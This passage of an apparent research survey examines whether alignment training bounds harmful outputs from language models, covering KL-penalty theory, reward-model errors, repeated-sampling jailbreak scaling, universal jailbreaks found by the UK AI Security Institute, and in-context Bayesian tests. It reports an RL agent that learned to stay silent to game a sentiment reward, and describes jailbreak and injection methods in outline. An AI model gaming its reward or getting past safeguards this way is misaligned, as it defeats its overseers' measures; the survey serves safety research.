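The comparisons may not constrain other responses at all. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between two compared responses, not how far either one moves from its base probability. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which the data compare only the first two of three possible responses. Infinitely many models then fit equally well, because the loss fixes the ratio of the first two and does not constrain the third. That third response could be a harmful one that nobody compared with anything.

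### Whether the penalty is to blame

Su and colleagues criticise the penalty for the opposite reason, that it lets harmful explanations survive training. Harmful explanations do survive when rewards are finite, but the stronger tilt in the table still limits harm to 0.45 per cent. They would also survive in a softmax network trained without the penalty.

The remedy that Su and colleagues propose changes the starting point of the tilt. For a harmful prompt x, they measure the penalty from the starting model's responses to a safer version of the prompt, x′, which they make by adding a sentence about ethical standards. The optimum becomes

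π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x′) × exp(r(x, y)/τ).

The reward now lowers the odds of harm from their level after the safer prompt. In the invented model, suppose the safer prompt reduces the base model's probability of harm from 99 to 50 per cent. The weaker tilt, with Δ/τ = 4, then reduces it to 1.8 per cent instead of 64. The safer prompt makes harmful responses less likely but does not remove them, since they still have positive probability.

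Su and colleagues tested the idea on one small open model by modifying DPO. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average success rate across direct requests and ten kinds of attack was 42.00 per cent with ordinary DPO and 36.95 per cent with the modified version. On 100 requests from AdvBench, a similar set, the averages were 28.40 and 20.89 per cent. The modified version had the lower success rate in 20 of the 22 individual comparisons and tied in the other two. On a test of helpfulness, the modified version scored 6.6, ordinary DPO 6.8 and the starting model 6.3.

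These results, from 2024, are evidence that the starting point matters, but the correction was far from strong. Even without an attack, the modified model complied with 23.5 per cent of HarmBench's direct requests. The method also relies on knowing which training prompts are harmful, because adding the safety sentence to every prompt made safety worse. Su and colleagues had another language model label the prompts.

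### Every prompt, or a sample of them

The main reply to the tilt argument is that its guarantee requires a correct reward at every prompt, while the training objective is an average over only a sample of prompts. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues state their results only for prompts that have a positive probability under the training distribution, and the model's behaviour at any other prompt does not affect the objective. The network may well generalise from the prompts it was trained on, but the tilt formula does not guarantee that it will.

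Prompts that are rare in training are almost as unprotected as prompts that are missing from it. By the identity used in the proof, a model π that misses the optimum π* at some prompt has an objective τ KL(π ‖ π*) below the maximum there. In the invented model, leaving the base model uncorrected after a long bad prompt lowers the objective at that prompt by 5.3τ. If such prompts make up one in a million of the training sample, the average objective falls by 0.0000053τ, too little to stand out among the other errors in training. A user who wants harmful output has a strong reason to look for these prompts.

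The reward also has to be correct for nearly every response. With the stronger tilt, a prompt that makes the base model harmful 99 per cent of the time produces harm only 0.45 per cent of the time after training. If the reward model mistakes one harmful response in a hundred for a harmless one, that figure rises to about 50 per cent. This is because the misjudged responses have a total probability of 0.99 per cent before training, the harmless ones have 1 per cent, and the tilt nearly eliminates everything else. A smaller τ barely helps, because the misjudged responses get the same reward as the harmless ones. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 raises harm to 1.4 per cent.

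Real reward models fall well short of this standard. Korbak and colleagues note that they are always proxies for what people want, that adversarial inputs can produce wrong scores, and that a language model trained against one can learn to exploit its errors. People also do not fully agree on the right answers. In the studies Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another 68 to 72 per cent of the time and with the researchers 63 to 77 per cent.

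### When the reward favours the wrong thing

If a harmful response scores above the harmless ones, the tilt makes it more likely. If its base probability is one in a million, a reward 10τ higher than theirs raises that probability to about 2 per cent, and a reward 20τ higher raises it to 99.8 per cent. Developers use the penalty partly to prevent this, on the theory that a model that stays close to trustworthy behaviour can't behave very badly.

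Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the theory fails when the penalty is measured from a model that only imitates trusted people. Suppose the trusted people never do some harmful thing, and their imitator does it once in a thousand times. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the trusted people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

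Their main theorem shows why a careful imitator leaves such possibilities open. The imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people will carry on as before until some event that has never happened, and will then pursue a given reward by any means. No past data can count against this hypothesis, because it agrees with ordinary behaviour until the event occurs. Its weight relative to the ordinary hypothesis depends only on how much longer its program is. An extra 20 bits, for example, would give it a relative weight of about one in a million, and switching to the behaviour it predicts would add about 14 nats of divergence.

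In the theorem, this cost depends on how simple the reward and the unprecedented event are, plus a term for the value the policy has to reach. It doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data rules out more events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The hypothesis resembles an ill-behaved component with a recognisable trigger, except that the trained model's pursuit of reward brings it out, rather than someone's choice of prompt.

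Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher, plain Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from plain Mixtral by a total of up to 10 or 20 nats over each conversation. It learned to say nothing, because silence tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, reliably earning half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, and staying silent after that added little.

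Making a behaviour with base probability p certain takes ln(1/p) nats, so a budget of 10 nats is enough to guarantee anything the base model does at least once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. When they had another language model compare transcripts, it chose plain Mixtral over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same budget.

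The experiment shows that training can amplify simple behaviour that the penalty was supposed to discourage, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no one can build, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. The teacher's silence was also not a response to a novel event. The result matters for the tilt argument because making τ smaller strengthens the correction where the reward is right but also increases the damage where the reward is wrong.

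Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, the true hypothesis is in the set, and any model within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted people. An action they would never take then has a probability of zero. This would remove the behaviour, but nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model.

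### How far current training uses the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with such a penalty. More recent work describes it as common but optional. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that RLHF typically includes one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls it a design choice. That paper studies the penalty in training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and describes this kind of training as the dominant way to improve models' reasoning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* allows the penalty strength to be zero, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists preference methods that use no reference model. None of these works reports how many commercial models now use the penalty.

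*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different form of the penalty, which compares the two models only on responses that a checker has verified as correct. The bounds above assume a penalty over all responses, so they do not apply to this version without a new derivation.

Dropping the penalty does not by itself weaken the case for a bound on harm. As τ approaches zero, Δ/τ grows without limit, and the ideal solution gives only the highest-scoring responses. If the reward is right at every prompt, that model does no harm. But real training stops long before reaching this solution, and the stopping point limits the correction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. A model stopped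 early need not be a tilt of the base model, and its average distance from the base model does not show how strongly training has corrected it at any particular prompt.

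## The view that the size of the remaining probability is what matters

In the last section's example, the stronger tilt keeps the probability of a harmful response at 0.45 per cent even after a long bad prompt. Whether that is low enough depends on how often someone can send the prompt. A user who sends it 154 times has an even chance of getting at least one harmful response. Since no softmax model gives harmful text a probability of exactly zero, researchers who take the quantitative view ask how much probability is left, how hard it is for an attacker to get a harmful response, and how likely one is to appear across a large number of ordinary users.

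### Sampling and prompting compared

If each response is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts produce at least one harmful response with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 10⁻⁶, a million attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Even without an attacker, a billion ordinary queries at that average rate would produce about 1,000 harmful responses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while developers usually test them on hundreds or thousands.

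The number of attempts needed is proportional to 1/p, but the prompt length in Wolf and colleagues' theorem grows only with ln(1/α). The table uses the same number for p and α, which is nearly right if the ill-behaved component always does harm and the other never does. The prompt lengths are for β = 5 and ε = 0.1.

| Remaining probability | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Expected cases in a billion queries | Prompt length from the theorem |
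|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 693 | 1,000,000 | 3 sentences |
| 10⁻⁶ | 693,000 | 1,000 | 4 sentences |
| 10⁻⁹ | 693 million | 1 | 5 sentences |
| 10⁻¹² | 693 billion | 0.001 | 7 sentences |

Between the first row and the last, the cost of sampling rises a billionfold and the prompt grows by four sentences.

Sampling works under much weaker conditions than prompting, which needs a persistent ill-behaved component. Sampling succeeds even against the memoryless source described earlier, which no prompt can influence. But the attacker has to recognise the one success among all the failures, which is hard if the response is a set of technical instructions that the attacker can't check. For prompting, the lengths in the table don't include the effort of finding text that favours the ill-behaved component.

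An attacker can combine prompting with repeated attempts, which can make even a weak prompt dangerous. If the starting weight is one in 66 million and β = 5, an attacker without a prompt needs about 46 million attempts for an even chance of success. Two suitable sentences raise the weight to about one in 3,000, which reduces the attempts needed to about 2,000.

How small p has to be also depends on how harmful the behaviour is. A thousand rude replies in a billion hardly matter, but one usable recipe for a weapon might lead to a catastrophe.

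### What limits on use change

A cap on context length restricts prompting but not sampling, and it does not restrict prompting much if a few sentences are enough. Rate limits mostly restrict sampling. At 1,000 queries a day, a million attempts take 2.7 years, although someone with 100 accounts could make them in ten days. A rate limit also slows the search for a working prompt, but it barely affects someone who already has one.

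Account bans work in a similar way. Suppose a provider's monitor catches one failed attempt in 100, and the provider closes the account at the first catch. With p = 10⁻⁶, each account has about one chance in 10,000 of getting a harmful response before it closes. With a prompt that raises p to one half, 99 per cent of accounts get a harmful response before they are closed.

Truncated sampling can prevent repeated attempts from producing a harmful response, but the response's low probability doesn't show whether it will. If the response depends on a single token with a probability of one in a million, top-p sampling at 0.95 will almost always exclude that token, and when it does, repeated attempts can't produce the response. If the response instead depends on ten choices that each have a probability of 25 per cent, its total probability is also about one in a million, but top-p sampling at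 0.95 excludes none of those choices.

### What a single answer misses

Many tests of language models use one answer per prompt, which the model produces by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at every step. A behaviour with a probability of 10 per cent may never appear in such a test, though users who get sampled responses will see it often.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose sampling many responses to each prompt and computing an upper bound on p. For yes-or-no outcomes they use the Clopper–Pearson confidence limit, which needs no assumptions about the model's distribution. If none of n samples is bad, the 95 per cent limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 1,024 samples, the number drawn in the paper's detailed examples, a clean result therefore shows only that p is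 below 0.3 per cent. Showing that p is below one in a million would take about three million clean samples for every prompt.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested it had forgotten them. When Scholten's team sampled its answers instead, the upper bound on the probability of a correct answer was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. They also put 100 harmful requests to three small open models, and greedy decoding again underestimated how toxic the responses were. These models are old and weak by current standards, but the statistical point applies to any model whose responses are sampled.

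Lowering the temperature brings sampled responses closer to the greedy answer and so reduces such leaks, but it makes all the model's output less varied. Scholten and colleagues instead train the model to be less random on the sensitive questions only, which reduced leaks in their experiments and largely preserved variety elsewhere. But their bounds apply to fixed prompts, and an untested prompt may have a much higher p.

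### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues try to predict how likely untested queries are to produce the behaviour. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour, and they study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

They turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Following extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, they assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

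For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of e⁻²⁰, or one in 485 million, and the worst of 1,000 has e⁻¹⁴, or one in 1.2 million. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by 0.7. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of e⁻⁹·⁸, or one in 18,000, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about one in 950 for the worst of 100,000. A developer who looked only at the responses to the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

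In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had another model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two of Anthropic's Claude models and the corresponding base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

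The average error was nevertheless 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. But a method for forecasting rare events has to work for tiny probabilities, and this one sometimes fails badly on them.

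Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which Jones and colleagues could compute without sampling. A harmful answer can take many forms, so in a smaller experiment they sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method correctly predicted that the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half 75 per cent of the time.

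They also found that the chance of at least one harmful response can be high even when every query has a low elicitation probability, because small probabilities add up over the many queries that a large user base sends. The forecasts apply less well to the attacker in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because they assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's responses sends queries from a different distribution. The experiments also extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six.

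### Why repeated attempts follow no fixed power law

Other researchers have measured how often an attacker succeeds by trying many random variations of the same refused request. Several reported that success follows a power law. In that case, every tenfold increase in attempts would divide the share of requests for which every attempt has failed by the same factor, and a developer could forecast the result of a million attempts from a few hundred. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that no such fixed factor exists.

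Biroli adapts a trap model from the physics of glasses, in which particles escape from traps of random depth. Each request has a barrier E, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance that one attempt succeeds. A barrier of 4.6 means a 1 per cent chance. The probability that a given request is still unbroken after N attempts is about exp(−N e^(−E)), which falls exponentially as N grows. The share of all requests still unbroken is the average of this probability over their barriers, which roughly follow a normal distribution.

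After N attempts, most of the unbroken requests have barriers above ln N. Each tenfold increase in N raises that threshold by 2.3. In the tail of a normal distribution, each further step of this size removes a larger fraction of the remaining requests, so the unbroken share falls by a larger factor each time. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli estimated an average barrier of 4.4 with a standard deviation of 1.76. With these values, about 77 per cent of requests would remain unbroken after 10 attempts, 37 per cent after 100, 7 per cent after 1,000 and 0.4 per cent after 10,000. The share falls by factors of 2, 5 and 17.

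The standard deviation of the barriers matters as well as their average. A wide spread means more easy requests and more very hard ones, so a model is weaker against a few attempts and stronger against many.

Biroli fitted the trap model to results from up to 100 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two Qwen models, then used it to predict the results of up to 10,000 attempts. The predicted share of unbroken requests was off by about 23 per cent on average. A rival method that assumes a fixed power law was off by 66 per cent for one model and 95 per cent for the other.

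Some researchers have also reported that the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential fall. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Once the attacker has broken almost all of the 400 requests, the hardest one determines the curve, and the probability that any single request survives falls exponentially with the number of attempts. When Biroli repeated the analysis with random subsets of the requests, larger subsets took more attempts to reach the exponential fall. The change in the curve therefore depends on the hardest request in the benchmark and need not reflect a change in how the model responds.

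The measurements depend heavily on which automated judge decides whether a response is harmful. For the smaller Qwen model, Granite Guardian flagged 4.4 per cent of responses, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3 per cent of the same responses. Biroli checked 500 responses by hand and found that 14 per cent of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79 per cent of HarmBench's. For the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 checked responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. The fast fall began after about 100 attempts with Granite as judge, but had not begun after 10,000 with HarmBench. It began so early with Granite largely because Granite had wrongly counted the hardest requests as broken.

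The judges also missed harmful responses. Of the 96 checked responses that neither had flagged, 3 were harmful. That sample is small, but unflagged responses made up 3.8 million of the 4 million in the experiment. If the sample is representative, both judges missed about 119,000 harmful responses, while at least one of them caught about 29,000.

Such errors are a problem for the quantitative view in general. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million and a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then about 999 flags in 1,000 are false. Measuring a very small p requires a judge that wrongly flags harmless responses even more rarely than the behaviour occurs.

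Biroli's formula fits different judges' labels about equally well, but the estimated barriers change with the judge. The experiments cover only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and sample without truncation. Most of the experiments vary a request by adding noise to its input vectors, which requires running the model oneself. A version that changed the characters of the text gave similar results, but only for one model.

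### Raising the cost with more reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can make them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes attacks harder on two of OpenAI's models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In many of their tasks, the attacker's success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the models had no special training against the attacks. In the clearest cases, the attacker supplied text meant to make the model get an arithmetic problem wrong, or planted an instruction in a web page for the model to obey.

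Unlike those tasks, requests for harmful information often have no unambiguous right answer. An automated attacker succeeded on these requests within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, which allowed some information that also has legitimate uses.

They also had 40 people try to break o1-preview by hand. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest of five levels of reasoning, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. If the attempts were independent, these figures would correspond to success rates of 9 per cent at the lowest level and 4 per cent at the highest. More reasoning about doubled the number of attempts needed, which is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold steps in the table above.

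Later work shows that the benefit depends on the setting. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer. But if an attacker can see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. One possible reason is that, as with repeated sampling, a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, so it is a poor substitute for training. Zaremba and colleagues also found an attack that makes the model reason less, although a provider could watch for unusually short reasoning.

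### The effort needed to break deployed systems

Outsiders usually cannot measure p for commercial systems, but they can measure how long an expert takes to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found one in every system they examined. However, the expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

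Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gives the times as about 10 minutes for the first model and over seven hours for the second. The attack on the first model was already public, so part of the difference is between reusing a known technique and finding a new one. The gains were also uneven. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, and the latest models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and five hours.

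Davies attributes the improvement to targeted work by developers, such as training for robustness and adding separate classifiers that check conversations, rather than to the models' greater intelligence. In a competition the institute ran with the company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Part of the gain comes from classifiers outside the model, so the longer times don't show that the model's own p has fallen.

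Results from 2026 are mixed. The institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

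In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost in money. It compared four leading models on chemical, biological and cyber misuse and reported that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. This is compatible with the institute's findings on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI changed the safeguards between the institute's tests and the launch, and the two groups used different attacks.

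Hours and dollars also measure something different from the number of attempts in the sampling formula. Someone who relies on sampling has to repeat the effort for every harmful response, while someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or publish it. If 1,000 people use a technique that took seven hours to find, the search works out to about 25 seconds per person. How much protection seven hours gives therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the technique.

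## Whether real models respond to context as the theorems assume

The time and money testers spend breaking deployed systems show how hard it is to find a working prompt, but not why the prompt works. Wolf and colleagues' explanation depends on two claims about real models that experiments can check. The first is that context updates a model as Bayes' rule updates a mixture with fixed starting weights. The second is that alignment training changes only those weights and leaves each component's behaviour unchanged. If training also corrects the responses to each prompt, a tilt describes the model better, and harm may stay bounded.

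### An ill-behaved copy of Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an aligned open model from 2023, on statements that express one unwanted behaviour, and used it to represent the ill-behaved component. The statements came from a collection by Ethan Perez and colleagues that covers more than 100 behaviours. They used the original chat model as the well-behaved component because it already behaved well.

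In one experiment, the stand-in wrote texts of increasing length, and Wolf and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next sentence. For agreeableness, the divergence stayed between about 20 and 30 nats, and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio grew by no more than about 50 per sentence. The earlier worked examples used these values for β, β′ and σ². β was still about 20 when the text opened with a neutral passage and one badly behaved sentence.

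Another experiment tested the prediction that the stand-in's text makes the chat model more like the stand-in until the divergence between them reaches zero. The divergence did fall over the first three sentences. Wolf and colleagues fitted a straight line to the fall, took ln 1/α from its starting height and β from its slope, and found that the ratio of ln 1/α to β was 3. The theory therefore predicts a change in behaviour after about three sentences, and the chat model did start to misbehave at around that length, though it still tried to avoid the unwanted behaviour in some responses. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

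These results support the theorem's central idea, that a few sentences of bad text can take over an aligned model, but they are much weaker as measurements of α and β.

Both experiments measure the divergence of the same chat model from the same stand-in, but it stays above 20 nats in the first and falls towards zero in the second. The prompt format probably explains the difference. In the second experiment, each sentence of the prompt ended with a marker that closes the user's turn, and the chat model's behaviour is known to depend on the format of such statements. If so, the chat model in the first experiment was hardly responding to the bad text. This is still consistent with a mixture, because the format is part of the text, but β then depends on the format as well as on the behaviour.

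The fitted line also has the wrong shape for an exact mixture. If a component has starting weight α, the sum of its divergences from the whole model over a text cannot exceed ln(1/α). If ln(1/α) is 18, the lower end of the range that Wolf and colleagues suggest, a ratio of 3 gives a slope of 6. The table compares that line with an exact mixture in which each sentence supplies 6 nats.

| Sentences already in the prompt | Divergence on the fitted line | Divergence in an exact mixture |
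|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 36 | 18.0 |

The line's total is twice the limit. In the exact mixture, the divergence stays nearly level for three sentences and then drops. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted formula is only an upper bound and that their extracted values of α and β are approximations.

They also state that a tuned copy is not a true component. If the copy were a component with weight α, the chat model would give every text at least α times the probability that the copy gives it, and fine-tuning does not ensure this. Wolf and colleagues argue that the copy should resemble a true component if the model's original training data included similar text. That is plausible, but the copy also learned the length and phrasing of the statements it was tuned on, and the chat model can pick these up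 from a few sentences in the prompt. Part of the fall in divergence may therefore come from imitating a style. A copy tuned on well-behaved statements in the same style would be a useful control.

The base model also misbehaved in this experiment. Its β was about a fifth of the chat model's. This appears to contradict the claim that training changes only the starting weight, α, but the difference in β may partly reflect a difference in α. A base model that starts closer to the stand-in has less distance to close, so its fitted slope will tend to be smaller for that reason alone.

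### A Bayesian formula for learning from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for how fast an exact Bayesian learner would do this. The task can be adopting a persona or complying with harmful requests, and the examples then play the same role as the bad sentences in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

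Take two tasks. Let ρ be the starting weight of the one that the examples demonstrate, a the probability that this task gives to its own examples, and b the probability that the other task gives to them. After n examples, the probability of another such example is

[ρ a^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) b^(Kn+1)] / [ρ a^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) b^(Kn)].

This is Bayes' rule, except that each example multiplies the odds of the demonstrated task by (a/b)^K. The exponent K, which Arora and colleagues call efficiency, lets an example count for more or less than one full update. In Theorem 1, α corresponds to ρ and β to K ln(a/b).

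If ρ is one in 1,000, a is 0.8, b is 0.1 and K is 1, each example adds 2.1 nats, and the odds become even after three or four examples. If K is 0.1, they become even after about 33. In both cases, the probability starts near 0.1 and levels off at 0.8. Lowering ρ, the starting weight, increases the number of examples needed but leaves the ceiling at a. Training that only lowers ρ should therefore have the same effect.

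### Small models with known components

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula where they knew the right answer. They trained small networks of 1 to 16 layers on artificial text from five random generators, called hidden Markov models. Each generator supplied an equal share of the text, so each was a true component with a starting weight of one fifth. Networks with one or two layers did not learn from examples in the prompt. In the deeper networks, the fitted starting weights were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be, and longer examples gave a higher K.

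The Bayesian formula was compared with three others that have no Bayesian derivation. Each error below is the typical error divided by the curve's average value.

| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting the rest from the first 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |

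The Bayesian formula described whole curves no better than the others, but it was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. However, given the first 10 per cent of the curve, the power law predicted the rest better for all the models with eight or more layers. The Bayesian formula's lead also depends partly on the simplifying assumption that each generator gives the same probability to examples from any other generator. Without that assumption, its extrapolation error was 0.182, the highest of any formula. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how models behave, but they do not claim to have proved it, since other formulas fit equally well.

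They then trained the networks to favour one generator over the other four, as a simple imitation of alignment. One method was supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on approved text. A small amount changed the starting weights a great deal but hardly changed the network's model of each generator. The weight shifted abruptly to the approved generator after a certain amount of training, and larger networks needed more training before this happened. Heavier training also lowered the probabilities that the network's versions of the disfavoured generators gave to their own examples, which lowered the ceiling.

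Direct preference optimisation lowered these probabilities for every generator, even the approved one, and all four formulas fitted worse as training continued. Even in this artificial setting, describing training as a change of starting weight works well only when the training is light.

### Base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1

The four formulas had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168 on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues then compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This is directly relevant to the earlier gap test, which depends on whether the two models converge after enough bad examples or stay apart.

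Three of the unsafe behaviours were personas that the model expressed by answering yes or no to statements. The fourth was compliance with HarmBench requests, which Arora and colleagues measured by the probability of one fixed opening phrase of a compliant answer. They report that training lowered the starting weight of the unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still brought the weight to its maximum. They conclude that instruction-tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge", where the prior is the starting weight.

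The ceilings they fitted do not support that conclusion. For the personas, the table gives a range because they fitted each trait together with its opposite.

| Behaviour in the examples | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, aligned | K, base | K, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
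| Psychopathy | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |

For harmful requests, the log-odds have a ceiling of 1.7 for the base model and −0.4 for the aligned one, so a gap of 2.1 nats remains however many examples the prompt contains. This is evidence for a correction at every prompt, but the correction is weak. It divides the odds by 8.5, whereas a tilt with Δ/τ equal to 10 would divide them by 22,000.

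After enough examples, the aligned model gives the answer that fits the demonstrated persona almost every time, while the base model does so only about six times in ten, not much better than guessing. Neither theory predicts that the aligned model will do better. The most likely reason is that it is better at following a pattern of questions and answers. The base model's performance also got worse in long contexts.

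The ceilings deserve some caution because they are fitted values, not observed rates of harm. For the aligned model, the fit to the harmful requests had an error of 0.19, about ten times the errors for the personas. The opening phrase is also a crude measure of compliance, because a model can comply without using it, or open with it and then refuse.

The finding that the weight always reaches its maximum partly follows from the method. Arora and colleagues constrained the fit so that each task gives a higher probability to its own examples than to others, which means the weight of the demonstrated task must approach 1 as examples accumulate. A stricter test would fit both models' curves together, letting only ρ differ between them, and measure how much worse the fit becomes.

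The values of K also do not confirm or refute Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that training raises β. K fell for the personas and rose for the harmful requests, and the evidence per example depends on a and b as well as K.

### Order and drift

If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner must have the martingale property. For example, a model might see 50 tosses of a biased coin and give heads a probability of 30 per cent on the next toss. If the model then invents 25 more tosses before predicting, those tosses contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian model's prediction must still average 30 per cent over many repetitions. If the average drifts, the model is treating tosses it made up as evidence about the coin.

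Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 respond to context as Bayesian inference would. With 50 observed coin tosses and 25 generated by the model, most of the models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100 generated tosses, the models failed more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test in words, about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

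A Bayesian learner should also become more certain at a known rate as it sees more data. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B did so too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the correct rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than GPT-3. If so, alignment training may make a model less Bayesian, which would be a problem for a theory that treats training as only a change of starting weight.

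Falck and colleagues limited most of their tests to short runs because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, it has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. They also deliberately used small artificial datasets, and all the models they tested are now old.

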